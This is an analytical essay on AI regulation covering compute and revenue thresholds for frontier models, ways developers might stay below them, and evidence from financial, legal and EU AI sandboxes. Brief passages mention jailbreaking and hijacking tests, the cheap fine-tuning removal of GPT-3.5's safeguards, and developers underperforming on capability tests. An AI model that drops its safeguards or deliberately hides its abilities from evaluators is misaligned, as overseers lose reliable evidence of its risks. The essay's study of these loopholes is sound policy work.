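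AI law has no good equivalent to a list of dangerous agents either. A pathogen has a stable name, and officials can register the laboratories that hold it, but new AI models appear constantly and anyone with the files can copy them. This is one reason legislators use training compute instead. Some dual-use AI safety research resembles the biological kind, because researchers create a dangerous capability to learn how to defend against it.

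The 2026 policy also exempts purely computational research from prohibition, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a federally funded scientist proposes to make the agent. In the meantime, an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This exemption is reasonable if someone checks the laboratory that turns a design into an organism, but the policy does not require that check of privately funded laboratories.

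## Exemptions for small developers and small training runs

Laws on powerful AI models usually exempt small ones, and legislators mostly measure size by training compute. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training begins, and more compute generally makes a model more capable. The developer's revenue is the other common measure.

### The main thresholds

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, under which a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*). The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick. The higher threshold is in the AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations matches the most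 advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk.

California's SB 53 bases developers' duties on both compute and revenue. According to the National Law Review, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

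New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced this test with California's two figures, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Threshold | What a developer below it is spared |
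|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 operations | Usually all the duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | The extra duties for systemic risk, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations | All the law's duties |
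| SB 53 (California) | $500 million in revenue | The published safety framework and the regular risk summaries for the state, but not the basic report on each new frontier model or the duty to report critical safety incidents |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The published safety framework and the other duties of large developers |

The EU thresholds are presumptions. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that a model above 10^23 that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above 10^25 can argue that it poses none. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold or learning that they will reach it, and they may learn this while still planning the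 training run.

Another EU rule protects firms that adapt someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, they normally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they cannot know that figure and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

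If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^23 operations takes roughly 69,000 chip-hours and costs about $140,000. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run.

### The case for sparing small developers

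The argument for exempting small developers rests on the fixed costs of compliance, as in Bradford's model of small-business exemptions. Yew and colleagues cite €400,000 as the highest compliance cost for some systems. That is about three times the compute bill for a model at the 10^23 threshold, but only about 0.3% of the bill for one at 10^26. A university group that had to pay €400,000 would probably not train the smaller model.

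California's legislators set the revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to an early analysis by State Assembly committee staff. The threshold was $100 million at first, and a later amendment raised it to $500 million.

Thresholds also let the AI Office spend more of its time on the few companies whose models could cause a disaster. It would learn little from the paperwork of thousands of laboratories that fine-tune small models. It is also fairly easy to check whether a training run exceeds a threshold, because large runs leave records such as chip purchases and electricity bills.

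### Whether small means safe

In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepted that future models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and might need further legislation.

There were already reasons for doubt when the law passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below 10^26. But in US government tests, they were far easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) or hijack with malicious instructions than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Weak safeguards matter less in a model that cannot do much harm, so these results are only partial evidence that the models were dangerous, but they do show that a smaller training run does not imply more careful work.

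Adapting a model can take almost no compute. Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). The EU's one-third rule would not cover this change because it is based on how much compute someone added, which is a reasonable guide to new abilities but a poor guide to whether safeguards have been lost.

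Specialised models are another gap. A model trained on genetic sequences may be useless at conversation and still help someone design a virus. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the laws in the table has a lower threshold for biological models.

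Revenue is a worse guide to danger than compute, because a company can raise billions before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without a product. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would classify it as a small frontier developer and exempt it from the safety framework requirement, although it could easily afford to comply. New York's original test, based on spending on compute, would have covered it. The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

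### Frontier models below 10^26

In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and the Carnegie Endowment expected the other major laboratories to pass that level soon. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and added that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan 2026).

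Whether Claude models count as "frontier models" under California's SB 53 depends on which training stages Anthropic counted. The law adds together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, so a company that counted only the original run could report 8 × 10^25 operations and still be over the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic clarified on social media that its figure includes the later stages. If so, most of the year's Claude models are not "frontier models" under the law.

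Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the company's largest models exceeded it. But the main duties apply to particular models. The safety framework has to cover the developer's frontier models, and the transparency report is due when the developer deploys a new one. California may therefore not require Anthropic to report on a Claude model that took 9 × 10^25 operations, even if that model led the field. This matters little for now because the company publishes detailed reports anyway. A less forthcoming rival that matched Anthropic's efficiency and never crossed 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53.

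The EU would probably still cover the same models, because its threshold is ten times lower and it counts more kinds of computation. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation (using one model to write training material for another). Even if a frontier model fell below 10^25 operations, the Commission could still designate it.

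### How quickly a threshold erodes

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. As Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes, researchers put models on a single scale of capability, then use data on training compute to distinguish gains due to larger runs from those due to better software.

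The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 operations today, with the same rental price as before.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost of compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | At the California and New York threshold |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | Below it, but above both EU thresholds |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million | Below the EU's systemic-risk threshold |
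| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 | Still general-purpose in the EU |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | $110,000 | Below every threshold |

The later rows are speculative because the rate is an average over past models, and nobody knows whether it will hold for four more years. A small company also can't use a method that a large one keeps secret, so it may lag well behind the table. But even at half that rate, a model that only a handful of companies could afford today would cost less than $4 million to train within four years.

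### Ways to stay below the line

A company should not be able to avoid California's SB 53 by splitting a training run, because the law counts the compute used for modifications along with the original run. Separate companies have a better chance. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an independent company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company did so alone. A court might treat two closely coordinated companies as one developer, but the text does not clearly require it.

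Setting up subsidiaries is a less promising way to stay under the revenue threshold, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliates. A start-up whose main investor earns billions may still qualify, since two companies are affiliates only if one controls the other or both are under common control, and a large minority stake may not amount to control.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, is harder to deal with. If the developer of the large model also releases the small one, the small model may need no report of its own. The EU's rule would count the compute used to generate the small model's training material, but it isn't clear that it would count the far larger amount used to train the large model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them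 cost more than $5 million.

EU providers may estimate compute from their chip use or from the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. The difference hardly matters for safety, but it lets a company near the threshold choose an estimate on either side of it.

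### What French employers did at 50 employees

The best evidence that firms respond to legal thresholds comes from labour law. In France, many duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees, including setting up a works council and preparing a formal plan for large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that an unusually large number of French firms between 1995 and 2007 had just under 50 employees, with a sharp drop at 50. It estimated that the rules burdened larger firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. In its model, the rules cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, mostly because productive firms stayed small and wages did not fully adjust. With flexible wages, the cost fell to 1.3%.

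Some of those firms may have reported fewer employees than they had. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that French firms clustered much less below the threshold in payroll records than in tax files, where firms report their own headcount. AI developers could similarly underreport their compute, because they also measure it themselves.

The same pattern is unlikely among the largest AI developers. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a safety framework costs little next to a $140 million training run. No company racing to build the best model would stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid publishing a framework. Efficient training explains Kaplan's figures better than avoidance does. Bunching is more likely at the EU's lower thresholds, where compliance is a larger share of the budget, and among firms that adapt other companies' models. Bunching would be hard to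 detect anyway, because only a few dozen developers work anywhere near 10^25 operations, whereas France has thousands of firms with about 50 employees.

### Updating the thresholds

Legislators expected the figures to go out of date. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without a new act of parliament, and Orrick expects the Commission's guidelines to change as the technology does. California's arrangement is weaker. Its Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General update the definitions, but legislators removed that power. If the department recommends a lower threshold on the due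 date and the legislature acts the same year, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, at the sixfold rate, the compute needed for today's frontier capabilities will have fallen by more than the fivefold gap between 10^26 and 2 × 10^25.

It is unclear whether the thresholds should rise or fall. The AI Act covers models that match "the most advanced models", a relative standard. If the most advanced models come to use far more compute, the Commission would have a reason to raise 10^25 so that the extra duties do not fall on ordinary products. SB 53 addresses catastrophes that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A model that can help cause one does not become safer when a better model appears, so California has a reason to lower its threshold as training becomes more efficient.

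Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also requires the department to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a trigger based on compute over one based on what a model can do. Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, but a developer gets the results only after training. The developer also usually runs the tests, and if it wants a low score, it can try less hard to bring out the model's abilities.

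Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a measure between the two called "pretraining loss", which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that companies agree not to go beyond certain levels until they can monitor their models well enough. A legal threshold based on pretraining loss would not erode as training became more efficient, because it measures the result of training rather than the effort. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures in response but listed serious drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

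A sensible law would require developers to test models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and base any further duties on the results. The threshold could then be fairly low, perhaps 10^24 operations, because a short battery of standard tests costs much less than a full safety framework, especially if a public body supplies the tests. The law would still need a lower threshold for biological models and a rule that counts distillation toward the threshold.

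*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November 2026 under which California would write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing from training to deployment. Taken literally, that would end the exemption for small developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats which companies to cover as one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years. If the standards apply to every company, their cost to a five-person start-up will matter a great deal.

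### Small training runs under a treaty

Proposals to halt frontier AI also need an exemption for small training runs, because a ban on all training would outlaw spam filters and most university research. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

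The limit on chips makes the limit on operations enforceable. Under the same assumption about chip speed, 16 hidden chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but five years to reach 10^24. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, much of this protection would be gone after two years, because the same 16 chips could then match a present-day run of 10^24 operations in about 50 days. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Its allowance for small runs is safe only if the treaty also restricts some researchers who never train a large model.

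Another proposal, Plan A, would instead publish such research, assuming that governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit it. backslashN argues that Kaplan's disclosure undermines this plan, since unmonitored chips may soon be enough for a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations with the latest methods. That would occupy 25,000 chips for almost four months, which is hard to hide. A ceiling of 10^24 would be a hundred times lower, but at the sixfold rate that margin would disappear in just over two and a half years.

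## What sandboxes for finance and legal services achieved

In a regulatory sandbox, officials watch a product while real customers use it, whereas a size threshold exempts a developer without anyone looking at its product. AI sandboxes are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from other fields. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016, and Utah's Supreme Court opened one for legal services in 2020.

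### How the FCA's sandbox works

The FCA takes a firm through these steps:

1. The firm submits a description of its product and a plan for testing it. It must show that the product is within the FCA's remit, is genuinely innovative, benefits consumers, needs the FCA's help and is ready to test.
2. Staff make a first check within two to three weeks. A firm that fails gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.
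3. A panel of senior officials decides, usually within another 8 to 12 weeks.
4. A case officer helps the firm to prepare the test. If the product involves a regulated activity, the firm applies for a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only what the test plan allows.
5. The firm tests the product on a limited number of customers for about six months.
6. It sends the FCA a final report within three months and can ask for the restrictions on its licence to end.

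Firms in the FCA's sandbox get only limited relief from the rules. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the scheme "is not regulatory exempt", and a firm still needs authorisation for any regulated activity. The FCA can waive one of its own rules for a test, but not national or international law. It can also promise in a letter not to take enforcement action, but the promise lasts only as long as the test and does not stop customers from suing.

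The FCA also adds safeguards to suit each product. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes a company that promised to sell people's homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the value without interest. The FCA made the company hold extra capital in case it had to make the loans. Another company sent customers automated financial advice but told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it. Every firm needed a plan for closing its test early, and one used its plan after too few customers signed up.

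The FCA released the figures below under freedom of information law (FCA, 2026). They exclude January to March 2024, for which there is no separate count.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five rounds, July 2016 to April 2019 | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Last two rounds, July 2020 and June 2021 | 126 | 35 | 28% |
| Rolling applications to December 2023 | 128 | 6 | 5% |
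| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The shares are approximate, because the FCA worked out some counts from published totals and may not have decided every recent application.

By the FCA's count in October 2017, nine of the 50 firms accepted in the first two rounds of its sandbox could not go ahead with testing. Some failed to sign up the partners they needed. Banks had also refused accounts to some sandbox firms, particularly those working with digital currencies, and the FCA could not fix that by relaxing its own rules.

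The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reports that about 80% of firms that tested successfully were still operating. That figure excludes firms that dropped out, and it doesn't show how the survivors would have done without the sandbox.

### Whether entrants raised more money

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful attempt to measure whether the sandbox helps firms raise money. It compares firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA chose both groups, whereas a comparison with all other fintech firms would be misleading because the FCA picks promising ones. For example, a firm that entered in November 2016 had been in the sandbox during 2017, but a firm that entered in July 2018 had not. If the first firm's funding rose relative to the second's in 2017, the sandbox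 could be the cause.

In simplified form, their model is

funding(f, t) = β × entered(f, t) + firm effect(f) + quarter effect(t) + error

where f is a firm and t is a quarter of a year. "Entered" is 0 until the firm joins the sandbox and 1 from then on. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect all of them, such as an investment boom. The coefficient β measures what changes when a firm enters.

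The sample covered 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had yet to enter, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. The gain in capital peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

Cornelli and colleagues also compared sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered and found almost the same 15% gain. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business in early 2022, against about 60% of the others.

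The higher chance of raising money is a more reliable result than the 15% increase in the amount raised. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. Cornelli and colleagues therefore added 1 to every amount before taking the logarithm, but this makes the estimated percentage depend on the unit. When a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the logarithm rises by 13.8 if amounts are in dollars but by only 0.7 if they are in millions. Other statistical methods also showed a gain, so the direction of the effect seems reliable even if the exact percentage does not.

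A harder problem is that a firm may apply to the sandbox just when its product is ready, which is also when it would look for investors. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms' funding was already rising faster in the year before entry, which makes timing a less likely explanation, but they acknowledge that entry was not random.

Their other results suggest why investors took more notice. The gain was larger for young and small firms and among foreign and first-time investors, who would know least about a firm. It was about half as large for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. The FCA's involvement therefore seems to benefit entrants both by reassuring investors and by providing free help with the rules.

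### The effect on everyone else

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five rounds and found no such gain. They matched each entrant with a start-up of the same age in the same industry. Entrants did better than their matches, raising money in 17.4% of quarters against 12.8%. But entrants had raised money in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and 16.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. On this evidence, the FCA was good at choosing firms, but the sandbox did not make them more attractive to investors.

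Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from how each team adjusted for traits such as a firm's age and location. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entering the sandbox vary with these traits, and the headline figure in such a model can describe one type of firm instead of the average firm.

The two results also conflict less than they appear to. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that sandbox entry lowered the chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points. But that sample had only 38 entrants, so the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6, which easily includes the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. A modest benefit to entrants is therefore plausible.

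The more original finding by Hellmann and colleagues concerns firms that never entered the sandbox. When a company joined, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of the industry's existing start-ups raised money a year later. One possible reason is imitation. Early on, a crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by taking short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who later started a similar platform knew that the FCA would probably accept the same method.

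This evidence does not fully support Hellmann and colleagues' conclusion that the industry is the sandbox's "real beneficiary". They examined two outcomes in each of the four quarters after entry, and only three of the eight results showed a clear link. The FCA may also admit firms from industries that were about to grow quickly anyway. Comparing each industry with its own past accounts for lasting differences between industries, but not for a boom that happens to begin at the same time as the sandbox test.

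Neither study measured whether customers were better off. A firm that left the sandbox and sold 50,000 people insurance they didn't need would count as a success on every measure that Cornelli and colleagues used if it attracted investors, survived and got a patent. They say it was too early to judge the effect on consumers. Supporters of the EU's AI sandboxes nevertheless cite the funding result as evidence that the model works, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

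### Consumers, rivals and cheaper advice

The legal scholar Hilary Allen argues in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) and later work that sandboxes put consumers at risk for the sake of innovation. A regulator that runs one also promotes the industry it supervises. Governments that want to attract financial technology firms may then compete by offering lighter rules.

The British record doesn't show whether consumers were harmed. According to the FCA's first-year report, every test followed the standard safeguards, but the report gives no figure for how many customers, if any, lost money. The safeguards look serious and the FCA waives little law, so Allen's objection is stronger against schemes that suspend protections.

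Those schemes are often hard to identify. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* notes that many financial sandboxes in EU countries have no basis in statute and some have no transparent operating rules. The rapid spread of sandboxes shows that governments copied one another, but it does not show that they competed for business by lowering their regulatory standards.

The funding data are consistent with Knight and Mitchell's objection that a sandbox privileges the firms it admits. If foreign investors treat admission as an official endorsement, an equally good firm outside the sandbox is at a disadvantage. The FCA's *Theme 4* also shows that lack of genuine innovation was a reason for 58% of refusals in 2025/26. Some of those firms may have had a good idea that another firm had first.

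Firms in the UK Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox mostly gain the regulator's attention, because they still have to follow the rules. Rivals can also copy whatever the regulator has accepted, if Hellmann and colleagues are right about imitation. The risk of unfair advantage is greater when a sandbox lifts a costly duty from one firm but not from its competitors.

*Building FinTech Ecosystems* (2020), by Ross Buckley and co-authors, argues that regulators should spend their money on "innovation hubs", offices that answer firms' questions about the rules, rather than on sandboxes. It argues that a hub provides most of what people value in a sandbox at less cost and risk, and that sandboxes often get the credit for work that hubs do.

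The FCA runs both a sandbox and an advice service called Innovation Pathways. It reports that its whole innovation programme helped almost 1,000 firms in its first ten years. The sandbox had accepted only 172 by the end of 2023, so most of those firms got other kinds of help. In its 2019 evaluation, the FCA also credited its innovation work with cutting the time to authorisation by about 40%, but that figure covers firms from the whole programme, not just the sandbox.

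Sometimes a firm needs only advice from the regulator. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* gives the example of moneyGPS, an Australian company that wanted to offer digital financial guidance in the UK. It asked how the rules would apply, changed its plans in response and looked for a British partner, without testing anything on customers.

Buckley and co-authors are probably right that most firms need advice more than they need a sandbox. Firms whose chief executive already knew financial law gained less from the sandbox, which supports this view. But an advice office may reassure investors less than a sandbox does, partly because the FCA publishes the names of sandbox firms and keeps the names of advice clients private. An advice office also can't show what happens when real customers use a product. Firms evidently still want that opportunity, since in 2025/26 the sandbox received more applications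 than the advice service for the first time, by 142 to 113.

This suggests that a regulator with a small budget should open an advice office first and use live tests only for questions it cannot answer by giving advice, such as whether customers understand a warning.

### Arizona's sandbox with few entrants

Arizona opened the first state-run financial technology sandbox in the United States in 2018, but few firms joined. Participants could test a product for up to two years, on as many as 10,000 customers, without the usual state licence.

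The offer was worth little to a company that wanted to operate nationally. Arizona could lift only its own requirements, so federal law still applied, and a firm that wanted customers in Nevada also had to satisfy Nevada's rules. A lender planning to operate in 40 states would avoid one licence application for two years. The FCA, by comparison, can authorise a firm for the whole British market.

A scheme like this does little harm but teaches regulators little, because a handful of unusual firms cannot show how a rule works for a whole industry. It also fails a basic test for any exemption, which is enabling work that would not otherwise happen. Waiving one permission may change nothing if a firm still needs a dozen others before it can launch.

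### How Utah counted harm

American states generally let only lawyers give legal advice or own law firms. Utah's Supreme Court began waiving both rules for companies and charities in its sandbox in August 2020, because many people could not afford a lawyer. These waivers are real exemptions, unlike most of what the FCA offers. According to *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025), participants reported their activity so that the scheme's effects could be tracked, and the office that ran the sandbox published monthly figures on services, clients and complaints.

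Clients could also complain directly. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three kinds of harm:

- The client got an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result.
- The client failed to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice.
- The client bought a legal service that was unnecessary or inappropriate.

Other complaints, such as those about rude staff, went into a separate category. The table shows three counts over time. The first is from an early update by IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver. The second is from Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022), and the third is from IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation*. Some of the figures were calculated by dividing others.

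| | Early count | June 2022 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services delivered | About 3,000 | About 23,350 | More than 76,000 |
| All complaints | About 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Complaints about harm | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Services per complaint | 1,000 | 2,123 | About 5,400 |
| Services per complaint about harm | 1,500 | 3,892 | About 8,400 |

By January 2024, about 0.012% of services had led to a complaint about harm, slightly above the "fewer than 0.01%" that IAALS gives. In June 2022, the office judged that the companies had resolved every complaint satisfactorily. LawSites' *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) reports that these providers did not attract substantially more complaints than lawyers.

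These low rates probably understate the harm. Much of the information came from the companies, which had a reason to report few complaints. Clients may also not know they were harmed. Someone who loses a legal right because of bad advice, one of the three harms the office wanted to count, may never learn that the right existed. If only one harmed client in 20 complained, the true rate in January 2024 would have been about one in 420 services.

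Another warning sign is that the totals probably leave out some complaints. Between June 2022 and January 2024, participants delivered more than 50,000 services. The number of complaints about harm rose from six to nine, and the number of other complaints stayed at five. If the categories did not change, nobody in those 19 months formally complained about rudeness, delay or anything else short of harm, which would be remarkable for any business.

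Audits are a better check because they don't depend on clients noticing mistakes. IAALS reports that three audits of service quality found no material or substantial harm and rated the services at least satisfactory. But the audits covered only providers in the "moderate innovation" group, so they provide little evidence about the most experimental services.

IAALS is also not a fully independent evaluator, because it designed the model Utah based the sandbox on. Its evaluation is still more informative than anything comparable from the FCA's early years, because Utah decided in advance what would count as harm and published the results.

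### Why Utah narrowed the scheme

The court planned a two-year trial, then extended it to seven years in 2021. It later made entry harder, favouring projects with new ways to reach people who could not otherwise get legal help. The sandbox appears to have shrunk considerably. An undated list on the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Customer Feedback Form* includes only seven organisations.

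The more likely reason seems to be that too many entrants were doing ordinary legal work under new ownership. Harm is an unlikely reason, because there were so few complaints. The 2022 study found that charities were the only organisations in the sandbox that mainly served poor people. According to IAALS, the share of services involving lawyers rose from 72% to 79%. Encouraging legal technology had been an explicit goal, but LawSites' *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) reports that by 2025 no participant was running highly innovative software without a lawyer's oversight.

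Arizona, which also has a financial sandbox, took a different approach to legal services by letting people who are not lawyers own law firms under a permanent licence. LawSites counts 21 "law companies" there, such as LegalZoom, and says they make up about a sixth of the total, which implies roughly 125 licensed businesses. A permanent licence is worth more to an investor than a place in a trial that may end. But the 2022 study found that Arizona's businesses mostly served middle-income clients and small companies, so the larger scheme was not reaching the people Utah most wanted to help.

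Utah's narrower focus therefore suits the aim of serving poor people but conflicts with the aim of learning from many experiments. IAALS also warns that high entry costs and complexity may limit the sandbox's impact, and a charity is less able to pay those costs than a company with investors. Waiving the fees and helping with applications would probably improve access more than stricter entry tests alone.

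The trial ends in 2027, when the court will decide whether to keep the reforms. It will have years of evidence on services that involve lawyers but very little on software that gives legal advice by itself. The low complaint rates would be a poor reason to allow such software to be offered to the public, because hardly any of the 76,000 services used it.

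## AI sandboxes in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI sandboxes resemble Britain's financial sandbox more than Utah's legal one. In the EU's version, a regulator advises a firm and watches it test a product, but nearly all the usual rules still apply. Article 57 of the AI Act sets up the sandboxes, Article 58 covers how they run, and Article 59 lets some participants reuse personal data. Articles 60 and 60a cover real-world testing outside a sandbox. The Digital Omnibus amended this part of the Act in July 2026.

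### From application to exit report

Suppose Tarn, a fictional start-up in Lisbon, has built software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so once the high-risk duties apply, Tarn must complete a conformity assessment before it sells the product. This assessment checks the product against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Tarn doesn't know how to show that its rankings treat older applicants fairly, so it applies to join a sandbox. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that sandboxes are optional and also open to systems that are not high-risk.

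Under the amended text in *Article 58*, Tarn must get an answer within three months, and a small firm pays nothing unless its project causes exceptional costs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, listed the selection criteria:

- whether the firm needs the sandbox because of a specific legal or practical difficulty
- how much regulators would learn
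- how far the project serves the public interest
- how mature and economically viable the proposal is
- how innovative the system is.

In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, warned in its comments on the draft that authorities might find economic viability impossible to judge. The recitals of the final regulation mention maturity but not viability. They also say that a refused applicant's right of appeal should include access to the file and reasons for the decision.

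Once admitted, Tarn agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. The Commission's draft required the plan to include the project's objectives, an end date, the legal requirements at issue, safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The data protection authority takes part because job applications contain personal data. The EDPS wanted the plan to specify which kinds of data the firm could use and how it would protect people's rights.

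Tarn first runs its software on old applications. It then moves to optional real-world testing, for which the firm and the authority must agree on specific safeguards. For instance, the software might rank 500 current applicants while recruiters make their decisions without seeing the rankings. If the test reveals a significant risk that nobody can reduce, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently.

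At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what Tarn did, what the results were and what both sides learned. Tarn can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It can use both documents in its conformity assessment.

A firm that doesn't want a regulator so closely involved can instead use the testing rules in Article 60. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, suggests in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that well-resourced firms may prefer this route. The 2026 amendments widened Article 60 and added Article 60a, which the Commission had proposed for products with their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft. The new testing provisions start on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

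### What participants are spared

The table follows the amended text in *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

| Possible consequence | Does the sandbox remove it? |
|---|---|
| A fine under the AI Act | Yes, if the firm keeps to the plan and terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith |
| A fine under another law, such as data protection law | Only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance |
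| An order to correct or stop the test | No |
| Compensation for people the test harms | No |
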